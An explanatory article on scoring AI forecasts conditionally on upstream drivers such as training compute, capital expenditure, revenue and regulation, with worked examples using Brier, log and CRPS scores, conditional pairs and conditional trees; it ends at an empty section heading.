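# Scoring AI forecasts conditional on realized compute, investment and other upstream drivers

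## Two ways an AI forecast can be wrong

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a result and a date, such as the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by December, or the year in which a system first does a month of programming work unaided. Each forecast combines two guesses. The first is about the inputs to AI development: how much computing power, or compute, developers will use, how much money they will raise, and which laws will apply to them. The second is about how those inputs will affect what the systems can do. Conditional scoring grades the two guesses separately. Forecasters state what they expect under specified conditions, and once the actual conditions are known, evaluators grade the predictions that apply.

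Suppose the best system today scores 40% on a coding benchmark, and Ana and Ben each predict the best score a year from now. Ana expects the compute behind the best system to grow a little more than threefold, which is halfway to tenfold on a logarithmic scale. She thinks a tenfold increase would add 20 points, so she forecasts 50%. Ben expects tenfold growth, thinks it will add 30 points, and forecasts 70%. Compute then grows tenfold, and the best score is 60%. Both forecasts are off by 10 points. Ana would have forecast 60% if she had known the compute growth beforehand, but Ben had already predicted it correctly, so knowing it would not have changed his forecast.

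Compute is here the *upstream driver*: a quantity or event that affects AI capabilities and that people can forecast separately from them. Investment and regulation are others. A *scenario* is a stated value or path of one or more drivers, such as "training compute grows tenfold by December". A *response function* is what a forecaster believes capabilities will be at each value of the drivers; Ana's is 40 points plus 20 for every tenfold step. A *conditional forecast* supposes that a driver takes a stated value and gives the outcome for that case, while an *unconditional forecast* averages over everything the forecaster thinks the drivers may do. Ana's miss is all *scenario error*, the part that comes from expecting the wrong driver values. Ben's is all *response error*, the part that remains after someone puts the realized values in. (Real misses usually mix the two, and a later section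 works out the split for numerical forecasts.)

An error of Ana's size is easy to make. Frontier training compute has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Over three years, that range compounds to growth of between 64-fold and 216-fold, so two people who both think they are following the trend can differ by a little over a factor of three. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also separates the question of how much compute there will be from the question of how compute turns into capabilities. It treats the first as more tractable because compute has grown so steadily.

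For a response function in print, there is the work of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The outcome they study is the time horizon, by which the research organisation METR means the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that compute feeds both the training runs and the experiments from which better algorithms come, and derive

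growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

with c constant, so that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. They checked the shape of the relation on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share algorithms and differ in compute. The points lay near a straight line on logarithmic scales, though the authors do not consider this decisive.

They then ran the function on two scenarios. If compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, agents reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. If compute follows OpenAI's spending projections, which slow from about 2028, agents reach them in 2033. Suppose the milestone arrives in 2029. If spending never slowed, the 2033 forecast is off by four years, but the result is consistent with the response function. If spending did slow, the response function is wrong, perhaps because it assumes that experimental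 compute alone sets the pace of algorithmic progress, which excludes any speedup from AI systems doing research themselves.

### Different beliefs, same number

An unconditional forecast hides all this, and elementary probability shows why. Let Y be the event that the best score passes 60% by December, and D the event that training compute grows at least tenfold. The law of total probability states that

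P(Y) = P(Y given D) × P(D) + P(Y given not D) × P(not D).

More scenarios add more terms to the sum. The left side is the unconditional forecast, and the right side is an average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each scenario is. A great many combinations have the same average:

| Forecaster | P(D) | P(Y given D) | P(Y given not D) | P(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
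| Dev | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Emil | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Farah | 80% | 45% | 20% | 40% |

Dev thinks a tenfold jump in compute is unlikely but would have a large effect. Farah thinks it is likely but would have only a moderate effect. Emil thinks compute makes no difference. If asked only about Y, the three seem to agree. Asking about D as well distinguishes Farah from the other two, but only conditional forecasts distinguish Dev from Emil. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gave this as a reason for introducing conditional pairs, in which people forecast the same question twice, once assuming a condition is met and once assuming it is not. In its example, two people could agree on Bing's future share of the search market and on the future market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but have "very different mental models" of how one bears on the other.

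The law can also be used to check whether a forecaster's own answers are consistent. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and other groups for US growth forecasts, first unconditionally and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. (This is one step further down the chain, with AI progress as the condition and the economy as the outcome.) The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios, and the average probabilities they gave the scenarios were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The weighted average of the three forecasts is 2.47%, close to their median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. This is only a rough check, because the law applies to one person's probabilities and means and need not hold for medians taken across a group.

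Individual economists were less consistent. For between 11% and 21% of them, depending on the question, no distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios could fit their other answers. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their curve-fitting may be partly responsible. Some of the inconsistency probably arises because people work out their views as they forecast. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives the example of an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance, then considers the cases where a related event does and doesn't happen, and calculates 13%.

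### Scores, and what makes them proper

Grading any of these forecasts requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the three most common rules, all written as penalties, so lower scores are better.

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose compute grows tenfold and the benchmark score passes 60%. All three forecasters score 0.36 on the unconditional question, so that question doesn't distinguish between them. Dev best predicted the benchmark's response to compute. His conditional forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, compared with 0.30 for Farah's 45% and 0.36 for Emil's 40%. Farah best predicted the driver, compute, with a score of 0.04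 compared with 0.64 each for Dev and Emil.

The log score is −log p, where p is the probability (or, for a continuous outcome, the density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, Dev's 80% receives a penalty of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and Farah's 45% receives 0.80. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A person who gave 1% to an event that happens receives a log penalty of 4.6, and this penalty has no upper limit, whereas a Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log score for driver and outcome together splits exactly into a driver part and a response part.

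For outcomes that are numbers, such as a benchmark score, there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of x or less, and the second term is 0 below the actual result y and 1 from there upwards. An equivalent form is easier to compute by hand. Take the average distance between the result and a random draw from the forecast, then subtract half the average distance between two such draws. If a forecast puts half its weight on 50% and half on 70%, and the result is 60%, the CRPS is 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 points. For a forecast that is a single number the CRPS is simply the distance from the result, so Ana and Ben score 10 points each.

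All three rules are *proper*: a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to report what he or she believes. They are *strictly* proper, in that any other report does worse in expectation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition with the sign reversed, so that the forecaster maximizes a reward. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects to pay

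q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. A forecaster who believes 80% expects to pay 0.16 for saying so and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Plain absolute error, |p − y|, fails the test. With the same belief the honest report costs 0.32 in expectation and the claim of certainty costs 0.20, so the rule pays people to exaggerate.

Proper scoring rules remain proper for response functions, which state a whole distribution for the outcome at every value of another variable. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that if evaluators apply a proper rule to the distribution stated for the value that occurs, the true conditional distributions have the best expected score. The theorem doesn't cover values that have no chance of occurring. It also doesn't determine which proper rule to use, and two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even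 with unlimited data. Evaluators should therefore choose a rule before the results are in. Among the large public platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

### Why keep the two mistakes apart

The two errors need different corrections. Ana should recheck her sources on chips, data centres and money, and keep her view of compute's effects. Ben should do the reverse. If each learns only that their forecast was 10 points out, each may well change the part that was right.

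Luck makes this worse. Chloe, a third forecaster in the benchmark contest, expected the same slow compute growth as Ana but thought a tenfold increase in compute would add 40 points. Her forecast of 60% is exactly right because her two errors cancel. Next year all three correctly foresee another tenfold increase, which again adds 20 points and takes the best score to 80%. Ana forecasts 80%, Ben forecasts 90%, and Chloe, despite her perfect record, forecasts 100%.

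The same applies to groups of forecasters. If AI researchers forecast more accurately than generalists during an investment boom, they may have understood the technology better, or they may only have expected the boom. The difference matters to anyone deciding which group to trust about a future in which a new law or a power shortage limits compute.

Published results seldom show which kind of error occurred. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. That error is almost the same size as Ana's, but the two figures are equally consistent with forecasters who predicted compute correctly and underestimated how much it would raise scores.

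Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that is more suggestive, because it asked about revenue as well as benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises the aggregate forecast as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also from AI Futures Project, puts the shortfall at about a factor of two for the leading companies' combined revenue. One participant, reviewing their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Revenue helps to pay for compute, so the aggregate benchmark forecast may have been about right because two errors cancelled, as in Chloe's case. It is just as possible that a year's revenue has little effect on the same year's benchmark scores, so that the revenue error barely affected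 the benchmark forecast. Benchmark forecasts at two levels of revenue would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Commentators also confuse the two questions. Each main GPT model from OpenAI had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations of pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training), according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which is a fact about the driver. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's effort to scale post-training, the later stage that refines a pretrained model. Although the smaller run seemed to support headlines that scaling was dead, whether pretraining had stopped improving models is a question about the response. tmychow's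 *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* gives evidence that it had not. From Meta's Llama 3 models, the post estimates how benchmark results rise with pretraining compute, and it finds GPT-4.5 on or above that trend.

Forecasters can disagree, just as they can be wrong, about which AI scenario will happen or about what will happen within a given scenario. In Karger and colleagues' figures for economists' 2030 growth forecasts, disagreement over growth within a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement over which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. These results contradict an argument by Cunningham, which Karger and colleagues cite, that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will progress. They don't show which economists are right.

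### What the method needs

Forecasters have to state their conditions in advance, precisely enough that nobody can later argue about which case occurred. A forecaster who explains a miss by saying that compute was lower than expected may be telling the truth, but readers can't check.

Someone then has to measure the drivers, which is difficult for AI. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers do not release the model itself), including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute figure, but none had a METR horizon. Costa chose the systems for an audit and does not claim they are a census, but the missing compute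 figures are for the models that most capability forecasts are about.

Enough questions also have to resolve. Evaluators can score only the branch that happens, so some forecasts are never scored, and a single result proves little. Suppose Dev's 80% is the right probability. The benchmark score will still fall short one time in five, and Dev's penalty will then be 0.64, while Emil, who thinks compute makes no difference, will get a penalty of 0.16.

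## Choose the drivers and decide how they will be measured

A driver is worth conditioning on if forecasters are unsure of it and someone will later publish its actual value. Training compute, the most obvious candidate, has become harder to check as developers have stopped disclosing it. Large technology firms have to report their capital expenditure, but that spending affects any particular model only indirectly.

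### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI last updated on 5 November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

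Grok 4 already held that record in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative published *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. On the 5× trend, a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP should have followed within about a year. Either scaling stalled or, more likely, companies did larger runs whose compute outsiders can't estimate. Costa's audit found no compute figure for any closed model released in 2026. The RAND question could therefore resolve to No even if someone trains such a model, because the developer may not disclose its compute.

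Official sources can fail too. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and depended on a government finding. Forecasters gave it a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled it in January 2025, almost a year before the deadline.

Even with full disclosure, evaluators would have to choose which operations to count. GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration of the shift to post-training, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million, but only after many experiments. A forecast that OpenAI's compute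 would grow by 80% would have been about right if measured by total research and development spending. But a response function that used only the compute for GPT-5's final training run would have predicted a worse model than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at coding and search.

The best model may also not come from the largest training run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3× its training compute, while the largest runs grew 5× a year, or 56× over the period. Under Ana's rule of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the first figure implies a gain of less than 10 points and the second a gain of 35.

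The right measure of compute depends on the response function. Whitfill and his co-authors derived a function that includes compute for experiments as well as training, so it requires a developer's total research compute. Epoch AI infers from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so this total can be much larger than training compute alone. A function fitted to the scores of finished models requires the compute of the final training run, and evaluators then have to decide whether to include the compute of a larger model that generated some of the training data.

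When a developer discloses nothing, evaluators can fall back on its data centres. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It now stands at 1.5 million, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a 90-day run on the whole site at 40% of peak would come to

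1.5 × 10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP,

about nine times the estimate for Grok 4. At 10% of peak, which happens with poorly optimised work, the answer is 1.2 × 10^27. The owner may also be using most of the site to serve customers. The method gives a rough ceiling on what a developer could have trained there, and evaluators shouldn't treat it as an estimate of what the developer did train.

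### Spending, prices and the length of runs

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their plans for the full year come to between $720 billion and $740 billion, which is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. In January the plans had come to about $80 billion less:

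| Company | Capex plan for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The figures come from company reports, but they vary with what each source counts. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four firms and reports that spending on property and equipment reached $230.4 billion in the latest quarter, up 118% from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's numbers imply a year-earlier total of about $114 billion for only four of these firms, so part of the difference must come from what each count includes. If a forecasting question had the condition "quarterly capex at least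 doubles", the condition would be met under PYMNTS's count but not under Fitzgerald's.

Finance leases are probably the reason. Under a finance lease, a company pays for equipment over time and reports it much as if it had bought it. Some companies include these leases in the capex they announce, and others don't. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company filings to add new finance leases to cash spending for all five firms. By that definition, capex grew 70% a year from GPT-4's release through 2025 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued.

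Capex also pays for much besides AI chips. At Google, about 35% of third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres and the rest to servers and networking equipment. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capex. The spending also takes time to affect capabilities, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A question about capabilities in 2028 should probably condition on capex in 2026 and 2027.

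Forecasters seem unsure enough about capex to make it worth using as a driver. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, but in Bank of America's November survey, which PYMNTS reports, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

Evaluators need the price of compute to convert spending into compute. Performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023 on Epoch AI's figures, in constant 2025 dollars. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a one-year question could easily cover a period of little change or a sharp rise. Epoch AI estimates the underlying chip sales from financial reports and analysts' figures because companies often don't publish exact numbers, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million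 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Epoch AI also reports that the cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. Multiplying by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the 5× annual growth in training compute, though this is only a rough check because the periods differ. Forecasters can therefore work out any one of these three quantities from the other two. If a question conditions on all three, the third value is either redundant or inconsistent with the first two.

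Training compute also depends on run length, because the same chips perform more operations when they run for longer. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing made up for it, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Over three years, compute would grow about 46× instead of 125×. Run length helps explain why a compute forecast missed, but it adds little once forecasters have conditioned on training compute.

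### Inference compute, revenue and regulation

Inference compute is the compute that developers and their customers use to run finished models. It can mean the industry's total capacity or the amount used on a single problem. The amount per problem usually matters more for a benchmark score, and evaluators can limit it in advance by asking for the best result at, say, no more than $10 a task.

Total capacity is harder to measure, partly because its growth rate depends on the unit and the data series. In the year to late 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6×, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that total available capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Over three years, the first rate compounds to 16× and the second to 36×. The latest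 figure is also provisional. As Epoch AI notes, growth in sales may be slowing, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

Industry totals are a poor guide to one developer's compute because that developer's share of the total can change. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to the scenario AI 2027, projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5× a year, so that company's stock will grow about 3.4× a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI, and as their share grows, their compute will depend more closely on total chip production.

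Revenue pays for some of this compute. (Better models also bring in more revenue, a complication covered in a later section.) Figures for OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly come from announcements and press reports, often as an annualised run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, the run rate at the end of the year is much higher than the year's revenue. If revenue grows steadily at 3× a year, which is roughly Dean's projection for the leading company, the December run rate is about 1.57 times the revenue for that year. A question worded only as "revenue in 2027" allows an error of that size.

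The realized value of a regulatory driver is usually on the public record, but "a compute threshold applies" would still be too vague a condition. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26. Forecasters need to know which law and threshold are meant, and whether the date is when the law passes or when it starts to apply.

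Export controls also raise the problem of enforcement. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A forecaster who thinks export controls slow Chinese AI presumably means controls that keep chips out. It is better to ask separately about the rule and the number of chips that reach China than whether controls are "effective".

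### Is algorithmic efficiency a driver?

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying it by physical training compute gives *effective compute*. Companies don't report algorithmic efficiency, so researchers infer it from pairs of models that perform equally well on different amounts of compute. GPT-4, from March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and did better on MMLU and other benchmarks. That is a sixfold reduction in compute in 21 months, or at least 2.8× a year.

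Other comparisons give very different rates:

| What researchers compared | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| Prediction of text in two standard datasets | 2.5–2.8× |
| Harder multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA) | 3–10× |
| Mathematics and coding benchmarks | over 10× |
| GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, with about equal scores on one benchmark seven months apart | about 30× |

Some of the spread in these estimates is real, since methods have improved faster for mathematics and coding than for predicting text. Some comes from comparing just two models over a few months. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, also inflates the estimates unless researchers count the larger model's compute. The gains are not smooth either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by about 10×, which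 allowed OpenAI to make GPT-5 with a smaller run.

To see how much depends on this, take a forecaster, Gita, who expects compute to grow 5× and efficiency 3× over the next year, so that effective compute grows 15×. She starts from a benchmark score of 40%, adds 20 points for every tenfold step in effective compute, and forecasts 63.5%. Compute does grow 5×, but the score is 74%, so she misses by 10.5 points. If the evaluators treat only physical compute as a driver, the whole miss is response error, because she was right about compute. If they treat efficiency as a driver too, the split depends on whose estimate they use:

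| Estimate of realized efficiency gain | Gita's forecast with that value put in | Scenario error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 61.9% | −1.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 3× | 63.5% | 0 points | 10.5 points |
| 10× | 74.0% | 10.5 points | 0 points |
| 30× | 83.5% | 20.0 points | −9.5 points |

Depending on the row, she underestimated what effective compute does, judged it perfectly or overestimated it.

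The evaluators can't just look for a better estimate of efficiency, because these estimates come from capability results. Suppose they infer efficiency from the same benchmark, using Gita's own 20 points per tenfold step. A rise of 34 points then implies that effective compute grew 50×. Physical compute grew 5×, so efficiency must have grown 10×, and she has no response error, as would be true whatever the score. If they assume 25 points per step instead, they get an efficiency gain of 4.6× and a response error of 6.8 points, all of it due to the difference between 20 and 25. Inferring efficiency from another benchmark only partly helps, because an advance that raises one score often raises the other.

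It is therefore safer to condition on physical compute and treat efficiency as part of how capabilities respond to it. If Whitfill and his co-authors are right about experiments, compute produces efficiency gains anyway. The drawback is that an unforeseeable breakthrough will count as a forecaster's misunderstanding of that response. Evaluators who think this is unfair can publish a second split with efficiency as a driver, provided they name the efficiency estimate they will use beforehand.

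### Fix the definitions before anyone forecasts

Most of these choices are harmless if evaluators make them early. After the results are in, each is a chance to excuse a favourite forecaster. A workable order is:

1. Ask what the forecasters' response functions take as input, and choose one or two drivers that match. Drop any driver that the others already determine.
2. Write down the unit, the companies and the dates, and say whether the question concerns the largest run, the best model or a developer's total compute.
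3. Name the main source, a fallback and the date on which the evaluators will read off the value. Ignore later revisions, or report them separately.
4. Resolve the question for a past year from both sources. If they put that year in different branches, move the scenarios further apart or drop the driver.
5. Decide how to score when the realized value is only a range. If compute grew somewhere between 4× and 6×, Ana's rule gives anything from 12 to 15.6 points, so evaluators should score the forecast at both ends and treat a ranking that changes between them as a tie.
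6. State whether efficiency belongs to the drivers or to the response.

For outcomes at the end of 2027, the questions might read as follows. In each row the fallback comes after the semicolon.

| Driver | Question | Source; fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many FLOP, including post-training, did the final run of the model with the best benchmark score use? | Developer's statement or Epoch AI's estimate; a range from chips, days and 10–50% of peak speed |
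| Capital expenditure | How much did Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend on property and equipment in calendar 2027, including new finance leases? | Company filings; Epoch AI's series |
| Price of compute | How much more performance per dollar did AI chips sold in late 2027 offer than those sold in late 2026, after inflation? | Epoch AI; reported prices of a named chip |
| Run length | How many days did the best-scoring model's final run last? | Developer's statement; Epoch AI's estimate |
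| Inference capacity | How many H100-equivalents of AI chips did a named list of designers sell in 2027? | Epoch AI's sales data; Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
| AI revenue | What was OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue for calendar 2027, excluding run rates? | Published accounts; the midpoint of reports from two named outlets |
| Export controls | On 31 December 2027, did US rules require a licence to sell a named chip to China? | The published regulation; a Commerce Department statement |
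| Algorithmic efficiency (second split only) | By what factor did the compute needed for a fixed score on a different benchmark fall during 2027? | A named research group's estimate; a panel chosen in advance |

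## Choose a question format: pairs, trees, scenarios or response curves

Once the drivers are defined, forecasters can state how an outcome depends on them in four ways. They can answer a yes/no question twice, first assuming that the answer to another yes/no question is yes, then assuming it is no. They can also work through a tree of several such conditions, forecast under a few detailed scenarios, or forecast at several values of one driver. Generally, evaluators learn more about the response function from the later formats in this list, but forecasters need more time to complete them. The examples below all concern the best score on 31 December 2027 on the coding benchmark where today's best system scores 40%.

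### Conditional pairs

Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs early that year. The author of a pair picks two yes/no questions, a parent that serves as the condition and a child that people forecast for each of the parent's answers. For the benchmark, the two questions might be:

- Parent: Will the final training run of the model with the best score on 31 December 2027 have used at least ten times the compute of the final run behind today's best score?
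- Child: Will that best score be above 60%?

Dev, who thinks a jump in compute is unlikely but would matter a lot, answers 80% and 30%. With his 20% for the parent question, that makes three numbers, so a pair costs little once forecasters have read the definitions. (Metaculus scores only the branch that happens.)

In Metaculus's example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and 44% if it did not. They evidently thought Bing's share mattered somewhat. A month after the launch, Metaculus added histograms of the individual forecasts in each branch, which show whether an average of 44% comes from general agreement or from two opposed camps.

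Metaculus at first allowed only yes/no child questions in its conditional pairs. It later added numeric and date questions, so forecasters can give a full probability distribution for the best score in each branch. The parent must still be a yes/no question, which is awkward for a driver like compute because "at least tenfold" covers growth of both 10× and 100×, and each forecaster has to guess which is likelier.

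Suppose two forecasters both accept Ana's rule of 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute passes the threshold, one expects it to have grown about 10× and the other about 30×, so they forecast 60% and 69.5% for the same branch. They disagree only about how much compute there will be, but anyone comparing their answers would think they disagree about its effect. A narrower condition, such as growth of between 8× and 12×, would remove most of the ambiguity, but it probably won't be met, and the forecast will then go unscored.

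### Conditional trees

A conditional tree joins several conditions in sequence, with a probability for each branch and a forecast of the final outcome at the end of every path. Suppose that forecasters also consider whether Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will have announced, by February 2027, capex plans of over $1 trillion for the year. Dev's tree might look like this:

| Capex plans over $1 trillion? | Compute up at least tenfold? | Probability of this path | Chance of a score above 60% |
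|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 35% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 80% |
| No | No | 45% | 30% |

Dev thinks spending matters only because it makes a very large training run more likely, so once he knows what happened to compute, the capex plans don't change his forecast. A conditional pair with capex as the parent would have shown 45% and 35%, but not the reason for the difference.

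The Forecasting Research Institute used trees to find out which questions are worth asking. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records. The final outcome was AI-caused human extinction by 2100, not a capability, but the method would work for any yes/no outcome. In about an hour, each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named events that would change it a lot, and estimated how far each event would move it. The events had to be at least 10% likely, but interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic and improbable ones.

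The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions. The method's main drawback is the labour it takes, which grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four yes/no questions already make 16 paths.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve his or her forecast of the final outcome. Write U for the final outcome and c for the event in the question. Then

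value of information = P(c) × KL(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c), P(U)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The result is the expected saving in log score, so there is a simpler way to work it out. Forecasting 40% for the benchmark, Dev expects a log penalty of 0.673. If he first learned whether compute had grown tenfold, he would forecast either 80% or 30%, and his expected penalty would be

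0.2 × 0.500 + 0.8 × 0.611 = 0.589.

The value of information is the difference, 0.084. Forecasters who are nearly certain have little to gain from any answer, so McCaslin and colleagues divide this value by its maximum, the value of learning the final outcome. For Dev the maximum is 0.673, so the compute question is worth 12.5% of it. The same question is worth 3.3% to Farah and nothing to Emil, who thinks compute makes no difference. The capex question is worth only 0.8% to Dev, because capex changes his benchmark forecast only by changing his compute forecast.

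The metric measures how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. Dev's 12.5% comes entirely from his own probabilities, so it would be the same even if compute turned out to have no effect. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are, and suggest going back to the participants once the first questions resolve in 2030.

Two of their questions concern upstream drivers. One, from the interviews, was whether deep learning revenue would at least double in every two-year period from 2023 to 2030. It was worth an average of 1.68% of the maximum to the superforecasters. The other, a popular Metaculus question, was whether any US federal, state or local government would limit the compute available to anyone before 2050. It was worth 0.13%.

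The evidence is too weak to conclude that revenue is 13 times as informative as regulation. Only seven people answered the revenue question, and in the earlier one-minute round every answer to it implied a value of zero. The wording of the compute question may also explain its low value. A minor local limit would resolve it Yes, but a national law that restricted AI development in some other way would not.

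Averages over so few people can also depend on one of them. The most informative question for 2030, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, travel or housing, averaged 3.55% of the maximum score. One superforecaster thought this only 0.5% likely, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25% of the maximum, which contributed about 3.1 of the 3.55 points. None of the differences between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant. The evidence for the method as a whole is better, since the interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

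Evaluators can still use the metric to choose between candidate drivers, as long as they look at each forecaster's values as well as the average. If one forecaster finds a driver very informative and the others ignore it, they may really disagree about that driver, and conditional forecasts are a good way to test the disagreement.

### Scenario bundles

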